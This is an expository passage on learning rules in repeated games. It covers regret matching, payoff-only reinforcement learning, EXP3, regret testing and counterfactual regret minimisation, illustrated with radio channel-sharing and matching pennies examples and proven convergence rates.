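The chance of repeating the last action, which Hart and Mas-Colell call friction, is essential to the proof. If a player always switched when any switch had positive regret, two radios that collided on channel 1 would both move to channel 2, both move back, and alternate forever, as in fictitious play. With μ = 2, each radio instead moves with probability 1/2 after the first collision, so there is an even chance that only one does. If exactly one moves, both then stay where they are. The radio that moved has no reason to return, and the radio that stayed has zero regret because the collision it would have avoided by switching and the success it would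 have lost cancel out.

Hart and Mas-Colell could say little about how the record approaches the set, but it either converges to a pure Nash equilibrium or keeps leaving the set, by ever smaller distances. If it ever entered the set for good, every regret would be zero, nobody would switch, and the players would repeat one combination of actions forever. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so there the record must keep leaving.

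### Payoff-only feedback: estimating what the other actions would have paid

A radio that can detect only whether its own message got through cannot compute D(j, k). *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, also by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a version of regret matching for this case.

The player cannot see what action k would have paid in the rounds when it chose j, but it did receive payoffs in the rounds when it chose k. Hart and Mas-Colell use those rounds as a sample and correct for how often they occurred:

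C(j, k) = (1/T) [Σ over rounds with k of (pₜ(j)/pₜ(k)) × payoff − Σ over rounds with j of payoff]

Here pₜ(j) and pₜ(k) are the player's own probabilities of choosing j and k in round t. The correction works because the player chooses k with probability pₜ(k) and then multiplies the payoff by pₜ(j)/pₜ(k), which on average contributes pₜ(j) times the payoff of k. This is what the player would have received on average from playing k whenever it would have chosen j.

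Suppose a radio picks channel 1 with probability 0.8 and channel 2 with probability 0.2 for 100 rounds. It uses channel 1 in 80 rounds and gets 20 messages through, and uses channel 2 in 20 rounds and gets 15 through. Each success on channel 2 counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, so the radio estimates that channel 2 would have delivered 60 messages in the 80 rounds spent on channel 1. Channel 1 delivered 20 in those rounds, so the estimated regret for the switch from 1 to 2 is 40 in total, or 0.4 per round over all 100 rounds. For the opposite switch, each success on channel 1 counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The difference is 5 − 15 = −10, so the estimated regret is zero.

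These estimates become unreliable when an action is rare. If the radio had used channel 2 with probability 0.02, each success there would have counted 49 times in the total. If it had never tried channel 2, it would have learned nothing about it. Under the switching rule, every action except the latest has a very low probability once regrets are small. The players must therefore explore, giving every action some minimum probability in every round. Exploration lowers their payoff. For example, if two radios have settled on different channels and each tries the other's channel in 1% of rounds, they collide in about 2% of rounds. A fixed amount of exploration also leaves the players only near equilibrium. To reach it, they must reduce exploration over time, but slowly, because the weights grow as the smallest probabilities shrink.

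If all players follow this procedure, every limit point of the empirical distribution of joint play is a correlated equilibrium. So a radically uncoupled rule can reach the same set of equilibria as the version in which players see each other's actions. The theorem covers only the long run, and the size of the weights suggests that convergence may be slow when there are many actions.

### When only one player uses the rule

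The simpler form, which keeps one total per action, protects its user against any opponent. The switching rule does not, because a player with small regrets will very probably repeat its last action, and an opponent who knows this can take advantage.

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies uses the switching rule with μ = 4, and the mismatcher always shows the opposite of the matcher's previous coin. The matcher then wins only when it switches. Its regrets for not switching, one for each coin, build up until they settle at 2/3 per round, where it switches in one round out of six. It therefore loses five rounds out of six, although it could guarantee itself an even result on average. A larger μ makes the matcher more predictable, so it loses more often.

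The proof works when everyone uses the rule because, after many rounds, a single new observation barely changes anyone's regrets. Over a moderately long block of rounds, all the players therefore switch with nearly constant probabilities. Each player's moves within the block are then almost independent of the others', and the frequencies of its actions approach those at which switches into each action balance switches out of it. Blackwell's argument applies at that balance. The independence fails against the mismatcher, who reacts to the last coin.

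Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version that works against any opponents. The player calculates the balanced probabilities before each round, rather than waiting for its switches to balance out, and draws its action from them. Each switch regret then goes to zero at a rate of about 1/√T. However, the player has to solve a system of linear equations every round, and Hart and Mas-Colell preferred the simple rule as a description of unsophisticated behaviour. With two actions the equations are trivial, and this version is identical to the rule with one total per action.

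Cahn (2004), in *General procedures leading to correlated equilibria*, proved that all switch regrets of a single user of the simple switching rule also go to zero with probability one if the opponents are "not too sophisticated", even if they coordinate with each other. This condition compares two histories that differ only in what the user did in round t. The opponents' probabilities in round t + w may differ between the two histories by at most f(w)/g(t), where f can be any function and g must grow without limit, so the later a single action comes in the game, the less it may affect what the opponents do afterwards.

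Many opponents satisfy the condition. A TDMA radio with fixed time slots does, and so does an ALOHA radio that transmits with a fixed probability, because neither reacts to the learner. Players who use the switching rule also satisfy it, because one action changes their regrets by an amount of order 1/t. Smooth fictitious play satisfies it for the same reason. Ordinary fictitious play does not, because near a tie one action can reverse the player's choice, however late in the game. A radio that leaves a channel immediately after every collision also fails the condition, because its reaction is as strong in round 10,000 as in round 10. When the condition fails, the user's regret may still vanish, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

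Cahn's counterexample shows that even weak, slow reactions can do harm if they never fade. His opponent looks at what the user did M rounds ago and, with probability q, switches to the reply that is worst for the user. M can be arbitrarily large and q arbitrarily small. If the user's regrets did go to zero, the user would switch less and less and spend very long stretches on one action. Even a slow opponent would then find the worst reply and keep to it for most of each stretch, which would push the user's regret up again, so the regrets cannot go to zero.

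### Speed in potential games

For two decades, nobody knew whether regret matching reaches Nash equilibrium in potential games such as the channel game. Anagnostides and colleagues answered this for two versions of the per-action rule and got opposite results. They assume that agents exchange strategies, and ask whether the most recent play, rather than the record of play, comes close to equilibrium.

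In ordinary regret matching, a total can become very negative. In regret matching⁺, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, the player resets every negative total to zero after each round. Suppose a radio has used channel 1 successfully for 1,000 rounds while the other radio held channel 2. Its totals are (1, −1000) under the ordinary rule and (1, 0) under regret matching⁺. If channel 1 now becomes permanently busy and channel 2 becomes free, a radio using regret matching⁺ has totals of (1, 1) after one round and starts trying channel 2. A radio using the ordinary rule takes 1,001 rounds to reach the same totals.

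Anagnostides and colleagues build a game in which these delays compound. Two players with identical payoffs must move through a series of improving outcomes, and at each stage the only action that leads to the next outcome has a more negative total than at the stage before. With m actions, the players need at least m^(cm) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to get close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they start by choosing uniformly at random. Each player's regret still falls at the usual speed, so the record of joint play is within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after about 1/ε² rounds, but the current strategies take a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium.

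The convergence proof for regret matching⁺ tracks the potential, the shared function that defines these games. Suppose the players take turns and update only if they could gain more than ε. Each update then raises the player's payoff by at least the square of that possible gain, divided by the sum of the player's totals, and the potential rises by the same amount as the payoff. After T rounds, the sum of the totals is at most m√T, so the potential has risen by at least ε²√T/m. Because the potential cannot rise by more than its range Φ, the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium within about (mΦ)²/ε⁴ rounds.

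Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, found that the totals in this argument never grow that large. They prove an exact identity for each update, which implies that an update can lengthen the vector of totals by at most √(m−1) times the payoff improvement it produces. The improvements add up to at most Φ, so if the totals start at zero, regret never exceeds √(m−1)Φ, however long the game lasts. The bound on the number of rounds then falls to about mΦ²/ε². With ten actions, Φ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it falls from ten billion rounds to about 95,000.

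Fast convergence to a Nash equilibrium is of little use if the equilibrium is a bad one. Anagnostides and colleagues also cover symmetric games in which players start from the same strategy and update at the same time. These players always receive the same feedback, so their strategies stay identical. In the channel game, the only equilibrium they can reach is the mixed one, where half their messages fail. Radios that see the channels actually chosen avoid this because their random draws differ. But the proof of bounded regret requires exact expected payoffs and players who take turns, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana leave open the cases of noisy and payoff-only feedback.

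### Last play in zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, if both players' regret per round goes to zero, their average play approaches Nash equilibrium. Programs that solve large versions of poker rely on this, and several of the best known used regret matching⁺. The players' current strategies may still cycle. Li and Huang (2026) note in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* that current strategies under regret matching⁺ fail to converge even in some games with three actions per player.

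They study a variant called IREG-PRM⁺, which works without knowing the scale of the payoffs. In each round, both players go through these steps:

1. Divide the vector of totals by its sum to get a tentative strategy.
2. Use the payoffs against the opponent's tentative strategy as a prediction, and add them to the totals. Then subtract the same amount from every total, so that the length of the vector's positive part does not change.
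3. Turn the result into the strategy for this round, observe the payoffs against the opponent's actual strategy, and update the totals with them, resetting negative ones to zero.

The method needs two exchanges of strategies per round and an opponent who follows the same steps, so it belongs to self-play.

Li and Huang explain its convergence through the length of the vector of totals. The longer the vector, the less a new payoff changes the strategy, so the inverse of the length acts as a step size. They prove that the length always rises to a finite limit. The step size therefore settles at a positive value, and the current strategies converge to a single Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This holds even in games with many equilibria, where the frequencies in fictitious play may never settle.

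Li and Huang prove a fast rate only when the equilibrium is unique and the final step size is below a threshold that depends on the payoff table. Near the equilibrium, the gap then shrinks by a constant factor per round. In matching pennies, the final step size must be below 1/2. They ran the method on 216 random games and could determine the limit numerically in 184 of them. All 184 met the condition on the step size, and the median ratio of the predicted rate to the measured one was 1.000.

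Players can also use the same vector to track how close they are to equilibrium without computing the exploitability gap. Near equilibrium, the increase in the vector's squared length each round is proportional to the square of that gap. Li and Huang tested a similar measure on two simplified benchmark card games, Kuhn and Leduc poker. On logarithmic scales, its correlation with the true gap was 0.998 in Kuhn and 0.997 in Leduc, and using it reduced the number of exact gap computations by factors of 126 and 64.

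## Proofs for reinforcement learning from a player's own payoffs

Reinforcement learning from payoffs does not require a player to know the payoffs of actions it did not take, so a radio that learns only whether its own message got through can use it.

### Reinforcing whatever was rewarded

The simplest rules store one probability per action and raise it whenever the action pays. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a model of this kind in 1955, and Foster and Young cite it, along with a 1998 model by Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, as a standard example. In one common version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a player who plays a and receives r updates its probabilities like this:

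P(a) ← P(a) + θr(1 − P(a)), and P(c) ← P(c) − θrP(c) for every other action c

The constant θ sets the speed of learning. With θ = 0.1, a payoff of 1 raises the chosen action's probability from 0.25 to 0.325 and lowers every other probability by a tenth of its value.

Averaged over the player's random choice, the probability of a changes by θP(a)[u₁(a, y) − u₁(x, y)], where x is the player's strategy and y the opponent's. So an action gains probability when its payoff is higher than the player's average. Biologists use the same formula, the replicator equation, for the spread of types in a population. Play is at rest on average when all the actions in use have the same payoff, even if an unused action would have a higher one. Every pure strategy is therefore a resting point. For example, two radios that both use channel 1 with certainty collide forever, because neither ever tries channel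 2.

A player who starts out trying everything can still end up at a bad resting point. Suppose a lone radio starts with probability 1/2 on each of two channels, where channel 1 always pays 0.5 and channel 2 always pays 1. With θ = 0.5, each use of channel 1 cuts the probability of channel 2 by a quarter. The chance that the radio uses channel 1 in every round is about 9%. The average change still favours channel 2 at every stage, but that average comes from rare trials of channel 2 with large effects, and in about 9% of cases those trials never happen.

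Erev and Roth's model avoids this trap. The player adds each payoff to a total for the action that earned it and chooses actions in proportion to their totals. If the radio keeps using channel 1, the probability of channel 2 falls only as 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the radio eventually tries channel 2 again. But the average motion has the same direction as before, and therefore the same resting points. In matching pennies, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the replicator equation circles the equilibrium without approaching it. Bravo and Faure's *Reinforcement learning with restrictions on the action set* (2013) cites convergence results for time-independent rules mainly in simple settings, such as two-by-two games and two-player games with positive payoffs.

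### Individual Q-learning

A player can instead store an estimate of what each action pays. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write this estimate as Q. Leslie and Collins, in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, study a rule with three steps per round:

1. Choose an action with the softmax probabilities of smooth fictitious play, using the estimate Q(a) in place of the expected payoff.
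2. Receive the payoff r.
3. Update the estimate for the chosen action only: Q(a) ← Q(a) + (α/P(a))(r − Q(a)). The step size α shrinks slowly towards zero over time.

Suppose a radio chooses channel 1 with probability 0.25, its estimate for that channel is 0.5, and α is 0.01. When it uses channel 1, the effective step is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so a success raises the estimate to 0.52 and a collision lowers it to 0.48. When it uses another channel, the estimate does not change. On average, the estimate moves 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 of the way to the channel's expected payoff each round. The probability cancels, so the estimates for rare and common actions move at the same average rate.

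This is how the rule imitates smooth fictitious play. A smooth fictitious player sees the opponent's action and updates the expected payoffs of all its own actions at once, moving each by the same fraction towards the payoff that action would have earned that round. Individual Q-learning makes the same changes on average, but it updates one action at a time and keeps no record of the opponent. Its estimates may start at values that no belief about the opponent could produce. In the channel game, the expected payoffs of the two channels always add up to 1, whatever the other radio does, but a radio might start with estimates of 5 and 5. On average, the excess over 1 shrinks by the fraction α in each round, so the estimates soon come close to values that a belief could produce.

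The imitation is noisier than the original because an unlikely action gets a large effective step. When α is 0.01, an action with probability 0.01 has an effective step of 1, so a single payoff replaces the whole estimate. Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues explain in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) that capping the effective step keeps the estimates bounded. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), Leslie and Collins proved that if the estimates stay bounded and both players use the rule, their strategies converge with probability one in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games with identical payoffs. The limit is a *Nash distribution*, a pair of strategies in which each player's probabilities are the softmax response to the other's.

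A Nash distribution is usually close to a Nash equilibrium but not equal to one. Suppose that in matching pennies the matcher wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and the mismatcher loses 3. In the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/3, and each player's two actions pay the same. But a softmax player whose estimates for heads and tails are equal chooses each with probability 1/2, so the players cannot settle at the equilibrium. With β = 0.5, the matcher settles at showing heads with probability 0.40 and the mismatcher with probability 0.30. With β = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.35 and 0.32. Arslantas and colleagues' formulas imply that a softmax player with m actions loses at most β ln m per round compared with a best response, which is 0.07 for two actions and β = 0.1.

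To remove the error, the players must shrink β over time without giving up exploration. Bravo and Faure do this with a rule that uses only a player's own payoffs, in two-player games where each player's last action limits which actions they can play next. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a player cannot switch directly between rock and paper. They let 1/β grow without limit, but more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the probability of each inferior action falls slowly enough that the player never stops trying it. Average play approaches the set of Nash equilibria in zero-sum games, potential games and games in which one player has only two actions. The result concerns average play because the restriction on moves prevents the players' current strategies from settling.

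Individual Q-learning also fails where smooth fictitious play does, for example by cycling in Shapley's game. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, prevent these cycles in a related payoff-only algorithm by having the players learn at very different rates. The fast learner settles on its response before the slow learner has moved much, which removes the symmetry that drives the cycle. Their later paper extends the idea to individual Q-learning. These theorems describe only what happens in the limit, and *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) notes that Leslie and Collins gave no bound on how long individual Q-learning takes to converge.

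### Exponential weights with reweighted payoffs

The guarantees for individual Q-learning assume that the opponent also uses it. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced a rule in 1995 whose guarantee holds against any opponent. A later paper named it EXP3, for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Researchers now often write it in terms of losses, where the loss is 1 minus a payoff between 0 and 1:

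1. Keep a total L(a) of estimated losses for each action, starting at zero.
2. Play a with probability proportional to exp(−ηL(a)), where η is a small constant.
3. Divide the loss just received by the probability of the action played, and add the result to that action's total.

If a radio uses a channel with probability 0.25 and its message collides, it adds 1/0.25 = 4 to that channel's loss total. It uses the channel in a quarter of the rounds in which a message there would collide, so over those rounds it adds 1 on average, which is the true loss. Payoff-only regret matching uses the same kind of division to correct for rarely chosen actions.

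The proof follows the sum of the weights exp(−ηL(a)), which starts at m, the number of actions. The sum can never be smaller than the weight of the best single action, so it cannot fall far if some action has a small total loss. But every loss the player receives pushes the sum down by a factor of about exp(−η × loss), apart from an error that averages at most η²m/2 per round. Together, these facts imply that no fixed action beats the player, on average, by more than

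ln m/η + ηmT/2

over T rounds. The best choice of η makes this √(2mT ln m). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 167, or 0.017 per round, against 141 for regret matching with seen actions. With ten actions it is 679, against 316. The proof uses only the player's own random draws and allows the opponent to react to the whole past. The mismatcher who always shows the opposite of the matcher's last coin, for instance, can win at most 0.033 per round on average over 10,000 rounds against EXP3, on the original scale of −1 to 1. No payoff-only rule can improve on growth in proportion to √T against every opponent.

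EXP3 sums losses, whereas individual Q-learning averages payoffs. The totals grow with time, so the same difference in average payoff leads to an ever stronger preference, as if β were shrinking like 1/(ηt), and EXP3 therefore has no permanent smoothing error. A player who does not know T in advance can shrink η as the game goes on.

In *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games*, Chapman, Leslie and colleagues trace the zero-sum case to Alfredo Baños, who showed in 1968 that a player who does not know the payoffs can do as well in the long run as one who does. They credit Auer and colleagues with a more efficient method. If all players use EXP3 with a suitably shrinking η, they get the same guarantees as the per-action form of regret matching, so outside zero-sum games they may end up far from any Nash equilibrium.

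### Why no smooth uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that this limitation applies to a broad class of rules in which players adjust their strategies continuously and deterministically. Each player's direction of movement depends smoothly on everyone's current strategy and on the player's own payoffs. No rule in the class converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium. The result also covers payoff-only rules of this smooth, deterministic kind, because they use less information than the class allows.

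One of their proofs uses a game with three players who each choose left or right. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each plays left with probability 1/2. If player 3 instead earns 1.1 when it plays left and player 1 plays right, player 3 is willing to mix only if player 1 plays left with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. The new equilibrium is (0.524, 1/2, 1/2), so player 1 has to change its strategy although only player 3's payoffs have changed.

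A rule that reaches equilibrium in both games must stand still at (0.524, 1/2, 1/2) in the new one. Player 1's payoffs are identical in the two games, and an uncoupled rule for player 1 does not depend on player 3's payoffs. Player 1 must therefore also stand still at that point in the original game, where its equilibrium probability is 1/2. The same argument works for any probability near 1/2 and for each of the three players, so a player whose probability is slightly off does not correct it when the other two are at equilibrium.

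For play to converge, a small region of starting points around the equilibrium must shrink to a single point. Near the equilibrium, the region's volume changes at a rate equal to the sum of the rates at which the players correct their own errors. Each of these rates is zero here, so the region cannot shrink in every direction. Hart and Mas-Colell require play to converge exponentially near the equilibrium, which excludes the borderline case of slower convergence.

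Convergence remains possible in zero-sum and potential games because a player's own payoffs in these games carry information about the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell also compare their result with correlated equilibrium, which uncoupled rules can reach in every game. They tentatively suggest that coordination must come either from the equilibrium concept or from the way the players learn.

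### Random search with a short memory

Some random choices and two rounds of memory are enough to avoid the impossibility result. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a simple rule for games that have a pure equilibrium. If everyone played the same actions in the last two rounds and a player's own action was a best response, the player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks an action uniformly at random. Once the players play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it forever. Reaching that point takes ten rounds on average in the channel game. Remembering only one round is not enough, by the same reasoning as in the three-player game. A player who is already best-responding can never switch, because it cannot rule out that the current actions are the equilibrium, and this can make the real equilibrium unreachable.

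This rule requires players to see each other's actions, and it relies on all of them noticing the same repetition. It also searches at random. With five players, four actions each and a single pure equilibrium, play hits the equilibrium once in 1,024 rounds on average, and two hits in a row take about a million rounds.

### Regret testing

Foster and Young designed regret testing to find Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, with payoff-only feedback. They describe a player who draws actions from a hat and is sometimes distracted by the telephone:

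1. The hat holds a fixed number of tickets, each with the name of an action, so the mix of tickets defines a mixed strategy. In each round of a long "day", the player draws a ticket, plays that action and returns the ticket.
2. Occasionally the phone rings. During a call, the player picks an action uniformly at random instead.
3. At the end of the day, the player compares its average payoff from the hat with the average payoff of each action during calls.
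4. If some action did better than the hat by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random, and every possible hat has some chance. Otherwise it keeps the hat for another day.

Each player estimates its regret by occasionally trying actions at random, which shows what each action would have paid against the opponent's current strategy. Suppose two radios both use channel 1 all day. They earn almost nothing, but their random trials show that channel 2 nearly always works, so both pick new strategies. If the new strategies put them on different channels, the trials reveal nothing better, and both radios keep their strategies.

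The players can't tell when they have found an equilibrium, because neither can see the other's strategy or payoffs. An unlucky day can also make a player abandon a good hat. Foster and Young therefore compare how long the search takes with how long an equilibrium lasts. Near equilibrium, the chance that anyone changes hats falls exponentially with the length of the day, while the chance of finding an equilibrium within two days does not shrink in this way. If only one player is dissatisfied, it may pick a hat that makes the other dissatisfied too, and the next evening both may pick the hats of an equilibrium. A long enough day therefore makes the stays at equilibrium as long as desired relative to the searches.

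Foster and Young prove that, with suitable settings, play in any two-player game is within ε of equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late date. The same settings may not work for all games, because the proof needs a smaller tolerance when some player has a strategy that is almost dominant. The 2003 result does not apply because players choose hats at random. A player's next strategy therefore depends on its past random draws and is not a smooth function of the current strategies.

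### How many players, and in what sense play converges

With fixed settings, play cannot converge permanently, because an unlucky day eventually restarts the search. Foster and Young therefore also describe an *annealed* version, in which players tighten all their settings in stages. Each player stores only 2m + 3 numbers, but all players must share the count of stages.

Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extend the method to any number of players by having satisfied players also pick a new strategy with a small probability. They prove that in almost all games, when only some players are satisfied, the dissatisfied ones have a good chance of picking strategies that make at least one satisfied player dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction can then spread until everyone is searching, and all the players may land near an equilibrium together. In a further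 version, players tighten their settings in stages and, after each stage, search only near their latest strategy unless their regret is large. Without this restriction, each change of settings would restart the search, and play would leave equilibrium infinitely often.

| Version | Games | What the players' current strategies do |
|---|---|---|
| Regret testing, fixed settings | Two players | Are near equilibrium with high probability at any late date, but keep leaving it |
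| Regret testing, annealed | Two players | Are near equilibrium with a probability that rises to 1, though they may still leave it infinitely often |
| Germano and Lugosi, staged and local search | Any number of players, almost all games | Converge with probability one to a single Nash equilibrium |
| Germano and Lugosi, with small random changes to each player's own payoffs | Any number of players, all games | Converge with probability one to an approximate equilibrium |

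Talebi ranks convergence with probability one as the strongest of these senses. Germano and Lugosi first prove their results for players who see each other's actions, then extend them to payoff-only feedback by having each player try every action a set number of times at random moments. But all players must follow the same timetable, with periods that start together, so the method still needs some coordination.

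The search is slow partly because the players must detect small regrets from rare experiments. For two players with two actions each to be within 0.1 of equilibrium with probability 0.9, Foster and Young's sufficient conditions call for a tolerance of 0.0002, one phone call in about 77,000 rounds, hats with 54,000 tickets and days of about 7 × 10¹⁷ rounds. At a thousand rounds per second, one such day would take 21 million years to play. Much shorter days might work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

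The number of strategies to search also grows very quickly with the number of actions. With ten tickets per hat, there are 11 possible hats for two actions, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Two players with ten actions each have 8.5 billion pairs of hats. Germano and Lugosi's bound on the number of rounds grows like (1/ε)^C, where C is at least proportional to the total number of all players' actions. If C equalled that total, halving the error would take about 16 times as many rounds for two players with two actions each, and about a million times as many for two players with ten. But an uncoupled rule can reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only like 1/ε² and with the logarithm of the number of actions. Chapman and colleagues call regret testing essentially a randomised exhaustive search, and give up its guarantee for all games to get faster convergence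 in potential games and similar classes.

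## Proven learning speeds with exchanged strategies, seen actions and payoffs alone

Players who use regret testing spend almost all their rounds finding out what their own actions would pay against the others' current strategies. If the others announced those strategies, one message could replace a "day" of sampling. For two-player zero-sum games, researchers have proved how much time such announcements save and the fastest that any rule can learn without them.

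### What agents send each other

The simplest message is a list of action probabilities. If radio B announces that it will use channel 1 with probability 0.7, and radio A knows its own payoff function, A can work out that channel 1 will pay 0.3 on average and channel 2 will pay 0.7. Radio B could send the numbers 0.3 and 0.7 instead, but only if it knew A's payoffs. B knows them in a zero-sum game, but uncoupled rules exclude this knowledge in other games. Cai and colleagues treat the expected payoffs as feedback from the game itself, so neither player has to send them. This assumption suits a trainer that runs both players better than it suits two radios.

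Agents that see only their neighbours can share action frequencies with them. Eksin and Ribeiro (2016), in *Distributed Fictitious Play for Optimal Behavior of Multi-Agent Systems with Incomplete Information*, study robots with a common goal who are linked in a network and hold different beliefs about their surroundings. In one version, each robot averages its neighbours' action frequencies into a single list, assumes that everyone else draws actions from that list, and best-responds. They prove that if the robots' beliefs about their surroundings converge fast enough, play converges to a consensus equilibrium, in which all robots use the same strategy. This is useful for robots that should move in the same direction, but less so for radios that need to use different channels, because the only consensus equilibrium of the channel game is the mixed one, where half the messages fail. For games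 in which the agents' roles differ, Eksin and Ribeiro have each agent keep a separate list for every other agent and average these lists with its neighbours' lists.

Agents can also pool their regrets. In *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy, 2015), each agent runs the payoff-only version of regret matching, sends its whole table of switch regrets to its neighbours after every round, and mixes their tables into its own. An agent with four actions sends 16 numbers. All members of a group must have the same payoff function, since otherwise one agent's regrets would not be useful to another. If everyone follows the method, the record of joint play comes close to the set of correlated equilibria. Gharehshiran and colleagues could not derive a speed, but in their simulation with three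 agents, two of which shared regrets, play approached equilibrium faster than without sharing.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Exchanging strategies requires no messages when one program holds them all, as in counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007 for games such as poker. A poker player faces many decision points, each defined by the player's own cards and the bets so far, and the method runs a separate copy of regret matching at each one.

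Kuhn poker is small enough to show one step. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays 1 into the pot and gets one card. A player may then bet 1 more, and the other player calls or folds. Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player's current strategy bets with the king 90% of the time and with the jack 60% of the time. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6, so the second player reaches this point against a king with probability 0.15 and against a jack with probability 0.10.

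Folding loses 1 in either case, for a value of −0.25. Calling loses 2 to the king, which has weight 0.15, and wins 2 from the jack, which has weight 0.10, for a value of −0.30 + 0.20 = −0.10. If the second player currently folds half the time, their strategy is worth −0.175. The program adds 0.075 to the regret total for calling and subtracts 0.075 from the total for folding. The method is called counterfactual because the weights ignore the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach this point.

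Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at all its decision points. If regret matching keeps regret low at every decision point, the players' average strategies in a two-player zero-sum game approach Nash equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2), where T is the number of iterations.

The calculation uses the first player's 60% chance of betting with a jack. The program needs this number even when the first player holds the king, and no opponent at a real table would reveal it. Counterfactual regret minimisation therefore computes a strategy in advance, which the program then plays against real opponents. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant with regret matching⁺ on the two-player version of poker with fixed bet sizes. The computation took 1,579 rounds over 68 days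 on 4,800 processor cores. An opponent who knew the resulting strategy perfectly could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Bowling and colleagues stored only the players' latest strategies, which converged in practice, although this had not been proven.

### What exchange takes for granted

Separate devices need a common message format to exchange strategies. If a radio receives the number 0.7, the format must make clear which radio, channel and round that probability refers to.

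Standard treatments of fictitious play also assume that all players move in step, choose exact best responses and get information instantly, as Swenson, Kar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms*. They prove that convergence survives if players sometimes choose worse actions, as long as the resulting loss shrinks to zero over time. It can shrink at any speed, so the result covers networks with noisy channels or links that fail at random. They also give a condition under which players can update at different times. These results show that play converges, but not how fast.

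Reports must also be true. If the mismatcher in matching pennies announces heads with probability 0.7 but always shows tails, a trusting matcher shows heads and loses every round. A matcher who sees the coins would notice a lie this large within a few dozen rounds. But checking an announced probability to within 0.01 takes around 10,000 rounds, about as many as estimating it without the announcement. A player who has to verify reports therefore gives up most of the time saved by exchanging them. Pooled regrets are even harder to check, because they summarise rounds that the receiver did not see.

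### Exchanged strategies: a gap of about 1/T

When players exchange strategies, the fastest general rules shrink the exploitability gap in proportion to 1/T. One of them, optimistic multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(η × its total expected payoff so far), but counts the latest round's payoffs twice, in effect predicting that the next round will be like the last one.

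The prediction is good when the opponent's strategy changes little. Each player's regret is at most ln d/η, where d is its number of actions, plus a penalty for changes in its payoffs, minus a bonus for changes in its own strategy. In a two-player game, one player's payoffs change only when the other's strategy changes. In the sum of the two regrets, each player's bonus therefore cancels the other's penalty if η is at most 1/2. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and η = 1/2, total regret never exceeds 4 ln d, so the gap of average play is at most 4 ln d/T. For ten actions per player, the gap falls below 0.01 after 921 rounds.

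The current strategies of this rule can converge arbitrarily slowly. Cai and colleagues solve this by having each player play the running average:

1. Run the optimistic rule privately to get a strategy for this round.
2. Play the average of all the private strategies so far.
3. Receive the expected payoffs against the opponent's average.
4. Multiply these payoffs by the number of rounds and subtract the payoffs recovered in all earlier rounds. The result is what each action would have paid against the opponent's private strategy.
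5. Feed the recovered payoffs to the private rule.

Suppose the mismatcher's private probabilities of heads are 0.7 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 2. It plays 0.7 and then the average, 0.6, so the matcher's expected payoff from heads is 0.4 and then 0.2. The matcher computes 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, which is the expected payoff of heads against the private 0.5. The last strategies played now have the same guarantee as the average strategies, and the rate of 1/T matches the known lower bound for rules that learn only from expected payoffs. The method still has to compute averages, so it does not help players whose strategies are neural networks.

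The recovery in step 4 works only if the opponent also plays a running average. If the opponent plays heads with probability 0.7 for 99 rounds and then switches to 0.3, the matcher's payoff from heads falls from 0.4 to −0.4. The matcher then computes a payoff of 100 × (−0.4) − 99 × 0.4 = −79.6, although the lowest payoff in the game is −1. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track its regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret rule if the regret exceeds the method's bound.

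### Seen actions: T^(−1/2)

A player who sees only actions and payoffs must estimate the game from random draws, and the error of an average of T draws shrinks as T^(−1/2). Average play can easily reach this rate. If both players use regret matching with ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's regret is at most √(10T), so the gap for their average play falls below 0.01 within about 400,000 rounds. Fictitious play uses the same observed actions, but games built to slow it down show that it has no such guarantee.

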